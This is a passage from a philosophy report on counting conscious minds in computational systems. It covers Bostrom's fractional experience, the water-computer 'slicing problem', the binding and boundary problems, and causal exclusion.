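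For the computers in between, he sees no reason why one part of the experience should exist and another should not, because every component is equally unreliable. He also finds it implausible that a tiny drop in reliability could eliminate the whole experience. He concludes that the whole experience exists to a degree, which falls smoothly as the components become less reliable. One such system might produce 0.85 of a mind, and several together might produce more than one. (A physicalist can deny that any computer is conscious, but brains have unreliable parts too.)

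Bostrom offers 0.85 and 1.78 only as illustrations, without a formula. The figure of 0.00004 is the probability of a flawless run, which need not equal the amount of experience in such a run. The two rules below illustrate how much he leaves undecided. Bostrom proposes neither, but both give 1 for perfect gates and zero or nearly zero for random ones.

| Chance that each operation is correct, $r$ | Amount of experience if it equals $r^{1000}$ | Amount of experience if it equals $2r - 1$ |
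|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | about $10^{-301}$ | 0 |

For the same run at 99% reliability, the two rules give amounts of experience that differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The first rule also oddly implies that the longer a run lasts, the less experience there is at each moment, so even very reliable hardware would have almost none if the run were long enough. The second rule avoids this, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think that experience varies with reliability along a straight line rather than a curve.

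*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) gives a counting rule that equates the quantity of an experience with the greatest number of independent implementations of the computation that produces it. For ordinary computers, this number is usually proportional to the number of machines running the program, whatever their hardware. The rule works well for whole copies, but it can't yield 0.85 because we must first decide whether the lucky run counts as an implementation.

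### Less pain and milder pain

Bostrom considers calling this amount the "intensity" of experience but warns that the word is misleading. Intense pain feels different from mild pain, whereas 0.3 units of a pain would feel exactly like 1 unit. He says that there is less pain in the same sense as when the number of people who have a certain pain falls from two to one.

This comparison is clear for whole numbers. If two people are in pain and one recovers, that person no longer hurts. But when the quantity falls from 1 to 0.3, nobody stops hurting and nobody hurts less. Bostrom adds that a continuous quantity is no more mysterious than the length of a stick. However, he explained the quantity of pain by counting sufferers, which is like counting sticks, not measuring them. The comparison with length shows that continuous quantities make sense in general, but it doesn't show that the number of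 experiences is one of them.

Bostrom points out that more familiar differences in consciousness do not help his case, because they involve differences in quality that make it hard to tell whether the quantity differs too. When we fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, our awareness becomes more fragmented, and the fragments grow briefer and more diffuse until nothing is left. Infants and simpler animals also seem to differ from us in what their experience is like. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected do not help either, since people suspect that they have two minds precisely because the hemispheres seem to have different experiences.

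In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) also distinguish a faint experience from a partial one. They imagine Marcel, who tastes a madeleine dipped in warm tea and remembers his childhood bedroom. If we take away the tea and the taste and let the memory blur until only a dim glow remains, Marcel has very little experience left. He is still a whole conscious subject, because he definitely experiences the glow.

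### Fading in quantity

If only the quantity of Joe's experience falls, he isn't wrong about it, so Chalmers's objection to fading doesn't apply. When Joe says that the red is dazzling, it does look dazzling to him, but there may be only 0.4 of that experience where there used to be 1. He has no more reason to notice this than you would have to notice that your exact duplicate in another galaxy had died. Bostrom thinks this is a more plausible account of how Joe's qualia could fade, and that it undercuts Chalmers's argument for the principle of organizational invariance, though he doesn't claim that the principle is false.

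Bostrom's case gives us no reason to expect this to happen to Joe, however. The quantity falls there because the components become less reliable, but Joe's chips work perfectly. A critic of functionalism would have to add that a chip contributes less to the quantity of experience than a neuron does.

Bostrom's account also needs something like Mogensen's holism, so that the whole experience shrinks evenly whichever neurons are replaced first. Still, Chalmers argues for full experience by ruling out the alternatives, so a coherent alternative weakens his argument even if it is unproven.

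### Other ways to describe the lucky run

Someone who finds fractional experience hard to believe might say that a flawless run always produces the full experience, however unreliable the gates are. Maudlin's premise favors this view, since the lucky computer goes through the same activity as a perfect one. But the view implies that gates that worked like coin tosses would also produce the full experience if they happened to go through the right states, which would be hard to accept for a computationalist who has added conditions on implementation to exclude Putnam's rock.

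Another option is a sharp cutoff, where gates that are 99% reliable produce the full experience and very slightly less reliable gates produce none. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue against such sudden jumps. Even freezing water and snapping beams go through intermediate stages if we look closely enough. They point out that their opponents must deny that any possible series of small changes has an in-between stage. They know of one theory, integrated information theory, whose mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, and they think it draws implausibly sharp lines as a result. Bostrom can accept one sharp line, since it might always be definitely true or false that a system has some experience, even though the amount shrinks smoothly towards zero.

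It might instead be indeterminate whether the computer runs the program, and so indeterminate whether the experience exists. Bostrom replies that we could then refine our concept of a mind to allow fractional numbers, which would let us state definite truths where the ordinary concept is too vague. Such a refinement is most convincing when there is one natural scale, as there is for length. Here $r^{1000}$ and $2r - 1$ are both possible scales, and unless there is a reason to prefer one, a figure such as 0.85 may be falsely precise.

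Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave open the choice between fractions and indeterminacy. They admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, but they have seen no well-developed argument against fractional subjects from anyone who thinks consciousness depends on complex natural processes. Fractions have an advantage over indeterminacy if, as some philosophers hold, nothing at the fundamental level of reality is vague and the unity of a subject's experiences is fundamental. That unity then couldn't be vague, but it could still have a precise intermediate degree.

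Their own thesis is that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number. By a subject they mean a bundle of experiences that belong together, as Marcel's taste and memory do. One of their examples is an AI system with a large processor in orbit and 200 robots on the ground, each with its own processor. The system is plausibly one subject if the links between the processors are dense enough, and 201 if they are sparse. For some arrangements in between, no whole number seems right, and calling the system 101 subjects would wrongly suggest that it resembled 101 people.

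This only partly supports Bostrom. It counts against the assumption that minds must come in whole numbers, but the robots would have different experiences, and the number of minds is unclear because it is unclear which experiences belong together. Someone could accept all this and still deny that the same pain can exist 0.3 times.

The two views also lead to different answers to the objection that a fraction of a subject is inconceivable. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that we can't imagine what it is like to be between zero subjects and one, because there is no single, definite thing that it is like. Bostrom can't give this reply, since on his view 0.3 of a pain feels exactly like a whole one. Anyone who has been in pain can imagine how that feels, but it is still hard to conceive of there being less of it.

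## The slicing problem

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) argue against substrate-neutral computational theories in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*. Their thought experiment, which closely resembles Bostrom's divided wire, uses a water-based computer that splits into two at the press of a button. They ask how pressing the button affects the number of conscious minds.

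### A computer made of water

This computer uses pipes instead of wires. A stream of water in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe stands for 0. In the AND gate, if both input pipes are running, their streams collide and the water gathers in a cup around the output pipe and flows out as a 1. A single stream shoots past the cup and leaves through a drain. Another mechanism siphons off surplus water so that every 1 is a stream of the same size. The XOR gate swaps the drain and the output pipe, so colliding streams go down the drain and a single stream reaches the output. The gate therefore gives 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

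Together these make a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1:

$$\text{NAND}(a,b) = \text{XOR}\big(1,\ \text{AND}(a,b)\big)$$

The 1 on the right is a pipe with a permanent stream. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the AND gate sends out a stream that collides with the permanent one, and the output pipe stays empty. In the other three cases, the permanent stream flows through the output pipe, so the output is 1.

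Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. For a clock, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest a swimming pool with a motorized valve that opens at regular intervals. With enough memory, a water computer could run any program that an ordinary computer can, although it would be gigantic, malfunction often and need a lot of error correction. If some program is enough for consciousness on silicon, a substrate-neutral theory implies that it is also enough in water. A functionalist can't avoid this implication by requiring analog processing, because the amount of water in a pipe could serve as an analog quantity.

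The slicing problem is about how many experiences the water computer has, assuming for the sake of argument that it is conscious. Many people will doubt that plumbing can feel anything, just as they doubt that Block's nation of China can, but the argument doesn't rely on that doubt.

### One cut, two computers

A drawing of one of these gates on a page shows everything the gate does. The third dimension, which runs into the page, only makes the streams thicker. The designers can therefore put a slit halfway into the depth of every pipe and gate, and another down the middle of the pool. Pressing a button slides a thin, rigid sheet into each slit. The sheet lies parallel to the page, so it splits a stream along its length without blocking it. Pressing the button again slides the sheets out, and the streams merge.

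With the sheets in, water from the front half of a pipe can reach only the front half of the next gate, so food colouring poured into the front never tints the back. Each half has every gate of the original, whereas cutting a brain down the middle would give each side different circuits. Each half also runs the same program on the same inputs, with half the water. The sheets were part of the machine from the start, so nothing has been added to it.

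Each half also has depth, so it can be cut again. After $n$ rounds there are

$$2^n \text{ computers, each with } \frac{1}{2^n} \text{ of the water,}$$

and $2^n - 1$ sheets between them. The process ends when the streams become too thin to flow properly. If the pipes were a metre deep and a stream had to be at least a millimetre deep to work, nine rounds would be possible, which would give 512 computers.

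Unlike Bostrom's wire, the water computer can be divided with the same kind of cut in every part. The machine doesn't have to be taken apart and rebuilt, so rebuilding can't explain a change in experience. The cut is also easy to reverse, and unlike Bostrom's separated circuits, the halves need no adjustment to their supply.

Bostrom's insulator also differs from the sheet in that it changes only what would have happened. Water in a real pipe mixes, so the sheet changes what actually happens too, unless the flow is perfectly smooth. Bostrom accepts that the mind doubles and goes on to ask about fractions, whereas Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present the doubling as something computational theorists need to explain or avoid.

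### If each computer has its own experience

On the token reading, every running instance of the computation has its own experience. This is Duplication applied to computers. Pressing the button turns one experience into two, nine rounds produce 512, and removing the sheets brings the number back to one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call such an operation a consciousness-multiplying exploit, meaning one that is conceptually simple and increases the number of identical conscious entities in a system without materially changing its mass.

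If every conscious entity counts morally, it matters a great deal who controls the button. Pulling the sheets out reduces the number of minds, which might break a rule against killing. Pushing them in adds minds, which would be wrong if the program made them suffer. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compare pulling the sheets out to putting someone under general anaesthetic, which also removes a conscious mind reversibly and which many people don't consider even slightly bad.

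The comparison isn't exact, because an anaesthetic interrupts the patient's experience, whereas the reunited machine continues the thoughts that both halves were having when they merged. Any loss is only in the number of experiences, and it is hard to say who suffers it. This gives the token theorist some grounds for denying that merging is killing. Those grounds don't extend to suffering, because 512 agonies seem worse than one.

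### If each computation has one experience

To avoid the exploit, a theorist can say that the two halves share a single experience because they are doing exactly the same processing. On this type reading, an experience belongs to a kind of computation, no matter how many machines carry it out. The theorist can't say that the halves share an experience because they are close together, since someone could move them to different continents while keeping them synchronized.

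The button no longer changes the number of minds, but the problem returns once the halves differ. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that if someone adjusts a few valves in the back half, the type theorist has to accept at least one of three accounts of where a second experience comes from.

The simplest account is that any difference creates a second experience. Nudging one valve would then create one, as the sheet did on the token reading. Someone could cut the machine into 512 slices, disturb each in a slightly different way, and get 512 minds. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy count this as another exploit, though it doesn't strictly fit their definition, since the new minds are no longer identical. A type theorist could instead say that only a difference in how things feel matters, so most valve adjustments wouldn't add an experience. It makes sense to count two different experiences as two, but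 it is still odd that a complete second experience, with its own sounds, smells and memories, would come into being because the back half came to see a tomato as very slightly redder.

Perhaps, then, the second experience appears gradually. As the back half changes, it adds a corresponding fraction of an experience to the total. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that each half differs from the other by the same amount, so nothing determines which of them contributes the extra fraction. This objection seems answerable. When two circles partly overlap, the area they cover together is

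$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|,$$

and nobody has to decide which circle supplies the surplus. Their other objection is harder to meet. If the program is a human mind and only the visual part changes, does one subject have two lots of visual experience, or is there a second subject who sees but shares the first subject's hearing? Ordinary waking experience seems to belong to one subject with definite limits, and it is difficult to fit a half-separated subject into that picture. Schwitzgebel and Nelson would reply that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number, but a theorist who accepts this has given up the tidy count that made the type reading attractive.

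On the remaining account, a second experience appears once the halves differ by more than a certain amount. But someone could then bring the halves to that threshold and use a single valve to move them back and forth across it. The exploit would still exist, with the valve in place of the button.

Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, raises a different difficulty about halves that drift apart:

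1. The number of minds that exist now doesn't depend on what will happen later.
2. If two duplicates stayed in step for ever, the type theorist would say that they had one mind. So they have one mind now, even if they will differ tomorrow.
3. Each duplicate has the same mind tomorrow as it has today.
4. Therefore the duplicates will have the same mind tomorrow, although they will be thinking different things.

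The conclusion is absurd, but a type theorist can reject the third step. When a road forks, one road becomes two, and nobody infers that the branches are the same road. This reply is a problem for anyone who thinks that a mind must either continue as itself or end. But the slicing problem concerns only how many experiences exist at one moment, and the reply creates no difficulty for counting those.

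The moral consequences of the type reading are worse. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine Alice, Bob and Carol, who are all suffering in very similar but not identical computational states. Nudging them into exactly the same state would leave one sufferer instead of three. On some ways of adding up suffering, it could even be right to increase the pain of whoever suffers least so that all three match. Suppose Alice's pain measures 3 and Bob's and Carol's measure 8 each, for a total of 19. Raising Alice's pain to 8 and aligning the three states would reduce the total to 8, even though Bob and Carol would feel no relief and Alice would hurt more.

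This is a strong reason to reject the type reading, but not to reject functionalism. Anyone who accepts Unification for brains faces the same problem with three human patients in matching brain states. A functionalist can avoid the problem by counting tokens, but must then accept that pressing a button can increase the number of minds.

### Whether the uncut machine was already two

The exploit would disappear if the machine already contained two computers before anyone pressed the button. Campero and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. If an insulator can double an experience, they ask, is the insulator even needed? Without it, the top half of each wire already goes through the states the program requires, and so does the bottom half.

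The usual condition on implementation doesn't clearly rule this out. Chalmers required a system to respond correctly to inputs that never occur as well as to those that do. In the uncut water computer, for any input the program could receive, water enters both halves or neither, and the front half responds correctly. It goes wrong only if the two halves receive different inputs. If the back half counts as part of the front half's normal surroundings, the front half meets the condition.

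Anyone who accepts this will have to count far more than two computers, because a machine a metre deep has a front third and a middle tenth as well as a front half. If we again suppose that a millimetre is deep enough, the machine contains 500,500 such slabs, most of them overlapping, even counting only those whose faces lie at whole millimetres. The button would no longer multiply minds, but only because every thickly built computer would already contain many, which few functionalists will want to accept.

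A better answer is that the front half is not a separate computer until the sheet goes in. If someone plugs the front of a pipe in the uncut machine, water from the back flows into the space behind the plug, so what the front half does next depends on the back half. Kanai and Ma's test of intervening on a system's parts gives a principled reason for this answer. In reply to cases like Maudlin's Olympia, they add that the parts responsible for a system's responses to interventions must also contribute to its actual running, which rules out idle attachments. The water in each half does contribute, and once the sheet is in, each half responds to interventions without help from the other.

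Pruss argues that functionalists then face the opposite problem of counting too many minds after the cut. He starts with an electronic mind, duplicates every chip and wire, and paints one member of each pair red and the other blue. He then cuts through the solder that joins red parts to blue parts, one blob at a time, which leaves a red mind and a blue mind. But each pair of chips can also count as one component, which is in a given state when both chips are in that state and is "broken" when their states differ. Their states never differ, so the pairs together still run the program, and Pruss concludes that functionalism implies a third mind.

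His argument applies directly to the water computer. If any group of slices counts as a further computer, $N$ slices give

$$2^N - 1$$

minds, which is 3 for two slices, 15 for four and 255 for eight. The functionalist has a reasonable reply, however. After the cut, nothing in either half depends on whether the halves agree. If they disagreed, each would carry on as before, and the "broken" state would exist only as a label.

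Pruss anticipates this reply and adds a watcher who would blow up both machines at the first disagreement. A disagreement would then have a real effect, but the watcher never acts, and Pruss himself finds it implausible that an inactive watcher could create a mind. A functionalist who refuses to count idle machinery agrees, but one who counts it, and so thinks that Olympia's unused floats make her conscious, has no obvious way to exclude the third mind.

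### Whether experience should keep pace with matter

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy appeal to two intuitions against the exploit. One is that the total amount of experience should bear some relation, however complex, to the amount of physical material that produces it. Copying a whole human being would fit this intuition because it would double both the mass and the number of minds, but the sheet doubles only the number of minds.

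A strict conservation law would be false. A brain weighs the same in dreamless sleep as awake, and an elephant's brain weighs at least three times as much as ours, but this is no reason to think that elephants have three times our experience. The intuition has to be that when the material stays the same and keeps doing much the same thing, the total experience should stay roughly the same.

Some physical things do behave like this. If you cut a bar magnet across the middle, you get two magnets, each with a north and a south pole, but each is weaker than the original, and the total magnetism doesn't double. If experience is like magnetism, each half of the water computer should have less experience than the whole, and pressing the button shouldn't multiply the total. But half the water adds 23 and 45 just as well as all of it. For a computational functionalist, experience depends on the computation,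 so a thinner machine has just as much experience. The demand for conservation is therefore reasonable only for someone who already thinks that the physical material matters, and it can't be used to persuade a functionalist that it does.

The other intuition is that nature doesn't make sudden jumps of this kind. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite Chalmers's case against suddenly disappearing qualia, which involves replacing a single neuron. Inserting the sheet is simple to describe, but it is a far bigger physical change, because the sheet passes through every gate in the machine. It also takes time. While the sheet slides in, the streams are partly divided, and on Bostrom's account the second experience could come into being piece by piece or by degrees.

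Pruss doubts that any such account is available. He asks how many blobs of solder someone must cut before there are two minds, and he thinks any answer would be arbitrary. He also thinks that appealing to vagueness doesn't help. It may be vague whether a simple creature has a mind, but if the original mind is thinking about general relativity, the second mind either thinks the same sophisticated thoughts or doesn't think at all. Bostrom would deny this, since he holds that an experience can exist to a degree while keeping its full richness. The token theorist can thus avoid a sudden jump, but only by accepting partial or fractional experiences, and the slicing problem will still trouble anyone who can't believe in those.

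### Minds and copied files

A functionalist may accept the multiplication. If you copy a file, your laptop holds two files instead of one but weighs no more. If you open the same program in two windows, two instances of it run on one processor. Neither case violates a law of nature. If minds are computations, we should expect them to multiply just as easily.

The comparison answers the worry about mass. It is less helpful with the moral worry, because the number of agonies matters far more than the number of copies of a file. But a theory with disturbing moral consequences can still be true. Duplicating brains already has such consequences, and the sheet only makes them easier to bring about. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that a computational theorist may agree with all this. They ask for a considered response and warn against relying too much on any single intuition, since people once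 found it intuitive that the sun went round the earth.

The running programs, unlike the file, raise the question of how to count computations that are not separated in space. The two windows share a processor, which switches between them many times a second, so no sheet divides their computations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the clusters of graphics processors that run language models often interweave the computations for many different chat responses. If one of these computations would be conscious when run by itself, it is unclear whether the same holds when it is interwoven with others. Shiller describes one view on which a cluster could contain many minds and another on which it could contain at most one. He finds both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. Functionalists who accept the exploit therefore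 still need a rule for counting instances, which looks easier than it is in the water computer because a visible barrier separates them.

Nobody appears to have published a reply devoted to the slicing problem. Campero (2024) lists it among the unintuitive implications of computational functionalism in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* and leaves it to future work. Campero and colleagues restate it in their later taxonomy without taking a side. They rate it degree 3, which seems too high, because they say only that some people might find the doubling counterintuitive, and a counterintuitive number of minds doesn't imply that there are no minds.

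Physicalists can avoid this version of the problem by denying that water is conscious, but they still face the question of whether a similar cut would double the experience in whatever material they do consider conscious. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore find it uninteresting simply to insist on human brains. They look for features of a physical theory that would prevent any cut, even in principle, from leaving two complete copies of the original experience.

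## What a physicalist theory of consciousness must explain

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest three features that would help a physicalist theory deal with the slicing problem:

- a measure, meaning a physical way to determine how conscious a system is, which names the property that counts and ideally explains how that property gives rise to experience
- an account of unity, meaning a physical explanation of why many events in the brain make up one experience, and why that experience has limits
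- a use, meaning a reason why evolution would have recruited consciousness

They treat the measure and the account of unity as requirements. An evolutionary use for consciousness is optional, because consciousness might have no effects, in which case natural selection could not have favored it. They think field theories are the most promising. If the measure were the energy in a field, for instance, the two halves of a divided system would together have no more energy than the whole had, so dividing the system could not double the total experience.

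### Johnson's eight subproblems

The two requirements come from *Principia qualia* (Johnson, 2017), a short book that divides the problem of consciousness into eight parts. Johnson, whose popcorn example is discussed in this report, first put the book online in November 2016. It inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), where Gómez-Emilsson works, according to QRI's wiki page about the book, *PrincipiaQualia*.

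| Stage | Subproblem | What a solution would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics | Reality mapping | a formal vocabulary for consciousness that maps onto the world without ambiguity |
| Metaphysics | Substrate | a rule for which objects and processes in that vocabulary count towards consciousness |
| Mathematics | Boundary (binding) | a principled way to find the edges of a conscious system |
| Mathematics | Scale | a bridge from the smallest items, such as particles or single computations, to the size and duration of experiences |
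| Mathematics | Topology of information | a way to rearrange the information inside the boundary into a mathematical object with the same structure as the experience |
| Mathematics | State space | the kind of object this is, and the space of possible experiences it belongs to |
| Interpretation | Vocabulary | better words for experiences, which mark real divisions among them |
| Interpretation | Translation | a dictionary from the object's mathematical properties to felt qualities |

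Johnson claims that solving all eight problems is necessary for solving consciousness and may be sufficient. In *a review of principia qualia*, a reviewer who broadly accepts functionalism agrees that solving them is probably necessary and possibly sufficient, but complains that the book moves on to a theory of pleasure without doing so. The reviewer also objects to starting from finished physics and looking for consciousness inside it, because physicists got their theories from observations, and observations are experiences. A good theory of consciousness should therefore at least classify the observations that support physics as conscious.

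None of the eight problems covers how much consciousness a system has, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's measure is for, or what consciousness does. The substrate problem covers only which things count towards consciousness. The last three mathematical and interpretive tasks that deal with structure also make sense only if every experience matches some exact mathematical object. Johnson accepts this assumption and calls it qualia formalism. Someone who thinks that experiences can be vague in themselves will doubt that there is always one right object.

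### One ball, several brain areas

Suppose a yellow tennis ball flies past you. One part of your visual cortex responds mainly to its colour, another to its motion, and a third to its shape. These parts are centimetres apart, yet you see a single moving ball, and you hear the crowd as part of the same experience. The binding problem is to explain how separate physical events make up one experience.

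Part of this is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense. Your brain has to assign the yellow to the ball and the white to the line behind it, and a mechanism could do that. One cell for every combination would be wasteful, since ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions make 1,000 combinations, and each further feature with ten values multiplies that by ten. More plausibly, the brain groups features by location, or cells that respond to the same object fire in synchrony. Such a mechanism might fully explain how you hit the ball.

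Neurons firing in step would not obviously explain why you have one experience instead of several small ones, since two strangers who clap in time don't share an experience. A functionalist can reply that an experience is unified when its contents are available together, and that unity is nothing more than this. For example, you can report a ball's colour and direction in one sentence and use both to plan your swing. Critics think this explains only why we *say* our experience is unified. But that objection applies to every functional explanation of experience, so it adds little to the hard problem.

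Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that fields, unlike collections of cells, are unified by default. A field does extend continuously through the brain, so a theory has no gaps to bridge, but it also extends through the skull and across the room. If continuity were enough for unity, people in the same room would share one experience.

### Where a subject stops

In a later paper, *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that anyone who proposes a binding mechanism must also say what stops it. They credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed statement of this boundary problem, in 1998. A cell is an individual, but it is also part of an organ, an organism, a society and an ecosystem. Erwin Schrödinger had asked in 1951 why consciousness appears at the level of his body and not that of his cells or his state. The problem has attracted much less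 attention than binding. In March 2023, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched a database of research papers and found 92 on consciousness and the binding problem but only five that mentioned the boundary problem, two of them irrelevant.

Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, approached a similar problem from the computational side. They think a computational theory should supply a measure of consciousness, a number that rises with the richness of experience and can be compared across systems and over time. Anaesthetists already use a crude measure, the bispectral index, which turns a patient's brain waves into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 40 to 60 is supposed to mean that the patient is unconscious. Its makers fitted the index to data without a theory of consciousness, and about one surgical patient in a thousand still has some awareness during the operation.

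A better measure would face a different problem. If it gives your brain a high score, it will probably also give a high score to most of your brain, to your brain plus some irrelevant attachment, and to you and your neighbour taken together. Fekete and colleagues call these the system/subsystem, embodiment and hive mind problems. Edelman and Fekete point out in an earlier abstract that a theorist must explain why an experience belongs to a system of $N$ elements and to none of its subsystems, of which there are about $2^N$ (more than a million for twenty elements).

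One response is to search for the highest score. In an ordinary brain, the peak might cover most of both hemispheres, while in a patient whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, there might be a separate peak in each. Fekete and colleagues regard this as ad hoc, since nobody can check the result by looking into the patient's mind. They would rather find a property that only whole systems have. Let $\varphi(S)$ be the value of some property for a system $S$, and cut $S$ into a part $s$ and the remainder $\bar{s}$. In the simplest case, they require that for every possible cut,

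$$\varphi(s) + \varphi(\bar{s}) \neq \varphi(S).$$

So every part of $S$ makes a difference to the whole. The second condition is that $S$ not be a part that makes a difference to some larger whole. A property that meets both conditions is "systemic" for $S$.

For a toy example, let $\varphi$ count the pairs of elements that affect each other. Four elements that all affect one another have six pairs. Splitting them into two groups of two leaves only two pairs, and splitting them into one and three leaves three. If a fifth element doesn't affect the others, separating it from them leaves all six pairs intact, so it lies outside the system. Adding one weak link between the fifth element and one of the four makes seven pairs. Cutting off the fifth element would now leave only six, so the system's boundary expands to include it.

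Brains have links like this to the body, the air and other people, so a badly chosen property would let the system expand without limit. Fekete and colleagues prevent this by separating a system's internal interactions from its inputs and from the background conditions it needs to work. Where the system ends then depends on how the modeller sorts these. In their example, a swarm of bees looks more like one system if the equations for each bee's brain include the effects of the other bees, and less like one if they treat the other bees only as things it sees and smells. Experiments may not settle the matter either. Switching off the brain stem would end experience whether the brain stem takes part in experience or only keeps the rest of the brain running.

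Schwitzgebel, in *The Nesting Problem for Theories of Consciousness*, starts from the same paper and names the issue after its oddest form, in which conscious systems contain other conscious systems. Putnam tried to rule this out by stipulation, but Block's case of a person made of tiny inhabited ships suggests that no such rule can be right in general. A theorist could instead say that a subject is a peak of connectivity surrounded by weaker connections. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that the theorist must then decide how much weaker those connections have to be, and that a system complex enough for human experience will contain smaller peaks that are also surrounded by weaker connections. A theorist could also accept nested minds or, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson do, deny that the number of subjects is always definite.

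Physicalist theories that don't appeal to computation must also explain what marks the boundary of a mind. "The brain" is not a precise enough answer, because much of what happens in a brain seems to contribute nothing to experience. Field theorists need some feature of the field, perhaps a topological one, to mark the edge. That edge may not have to be sharp. In 2022 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compared the limit of awareness to the blurred boundary of a cloud, but in 2023 they asked why we experience hard boundaries. Introspection doesn't obviously show that the boundaries are hard. You never feel your neighbour's headache, but we would expect that even if the physical edge of your mind were slightly blurred.

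### The same for every observer

Supporters of sharp boundaries often add that the physical basis of consciousness must be Lorentz invariant, meaning that observers moving at different speeds must agree about it. In special relativity, such observers disagree about lengths, durations and whether distant events are simultaneous, but they agree about electric charge and about which events cause which. If consciousness depended on something they disagreed about, a patient could seemingly be in pain relative to the nurse but not relative to a passing astronaut.

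Gómez-Emilsson, in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, uses this requirement against theories on which resonance, or shared rhythm, sets the boundaries of a mind. He says that resonance varies continuously and is not Lorentz invariant, so it can't provide hard cuts. Synchrony does depend on the observer. Suppose two neurons a distance $\Delta x$ apart fire at the same moment according to the nurse. An astronaut moving at speed $v$ along the line between them will find that the firings are separated by

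$$\Delta t' = \frac{\gamma\, v\, \Delta x}{c^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For neurons 10 centimetres apart and an astronaut at 60% of the speed of light, this is 0.25 nanoseconds. A nerve impulse that lasts a millisecond for the nurse lasts 1.25 milliseconds for the astronaut, so the disagreement is one five-millionth of an impulse. It never exceeds about one three-millionth at any speed, because the impulse stretches by the same factor $\gamma$. Only a theory that required perfect synchrony would have a problem.

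Even that theory could avoid it by specifying synchrony in the frame in which the brain is at rest. The astronaut and the nurse can both calculate what happens in that frame, just as both can work out how long a table is when it isn't moving. Field theorists may need to do the same, since Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest energy or charge as possible measures of consciousness, and energy, unlike charge, varies between frames. The requirement is even less of a problem for functionalists, because causal relations between neurons are the same in every frame. It is therefore a reasonable requirement, but it excludes very little.

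In particular, it doesn't refute Tomasik, who thinks "conscious" is a fuzzy category like "table". A flat boulder becomes a table of sorts when hikers eat lunch on it, and no further fact settles whether it is one. Gómez-Emilsson thinks sharp physical boundaries would dissolve Tomasik's puzzle about fuzzy individuals. But agreement between observers doesn't make a category sharp. Everyone can agree on how many hairs a man has while it remains unclear whether he is bald. Likewise, all observers could agree on every physical fact about a snail and still find no definite answer to whether it is conscious.

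To exclude this possibility, a physicalist must also assume that there is always a definite fact about whether something feels. Many people find that assumption compelling when they think about pain, but it doesn't follow from physics. Physicists describe both sharp differences, such as those in electric charge, and things with vague boundaries, such as clouds. Mogensen's biological theory even relies on vagueness to answer the fading qualia argument. Physicalists also aren't alone in thinking that experience is independent of observers. Fekete and colleagues insist, as Kanai and Ma do, that no outside interpretation can determine what a computational system experiences.

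### Whether experience does anything

An account of why evolution used consciousness presupposes that consciousness has effects. The causal exclusion problem, which role functionalists face, threatens this on many physicalist views. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim is known for the argument behind it:

1. When you wince in pain, the firing of certain neurons is a sufficient cause of the wince.
2. The wince doesn't have two independent sufficient causes, as a death might if two bullets struck at once.
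3. Being in pain is a different property from having those neurons fire.
4. Therefore your being in pain does not cause the wince.

A physicalist who identifies pain with a neural or electromagnetic process rejects the third step, so pain has whatever effects that process has. This is an attraction of such theories, but realizer functionalists can give the same answer.

Role functionalists usually reply that pain and the firing don't compete as causes. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red explains the pecking better, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, if you would have winced whichever of several neural states had filled the role of pain, your being in pain may explain the wince better than the exact firing pattern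 does. Functionalists add that the argument would also count against neural causes. Firing is realized by particles as pain is realized by firing, so if the firing makes pain causally irrelevant, the particles make the firing causally irrelevant too. Kim had answers to this, and the debate continues. A field theorist who ties experience to a large-scale pattern, and not to an exact arrangement of the field, will need a similar reply.

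Identifying experience with a field helps only if the field itself has effects. *Fields or firings?* compares a field without effects to the whistle on a steam train, because changing the whistle's sound has no effect on the engine. The paper argues that if the brain's fields were like the whistle, applying outside fields through magnetic or electrical stimulation would probably not alter consciousness, but such stimulation does alter it. But magnetic stimulation can make neurons fire, so we would expect it to alter experience even if the brain's own fields did nothing.

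Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest, as an evolutionary explanation, that fields may speed up certain analog computations, though they say the idea needs much more investigation. They are probably right to treat an evolutionary explanation as optional, since a trait can have effects without having spread because of them. For example, the sound of a heartbeat helps doctors, but hearts did not evolve to make it. The effects of experience are harder to treat as optional, because researchers learn what people experience mainly from what they say. If experience made no difference to speech, those reports would need some other connection to experience before researchers could use them as evidence for any theory of consciousness, including a field theory.

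### Criteria from outside the school

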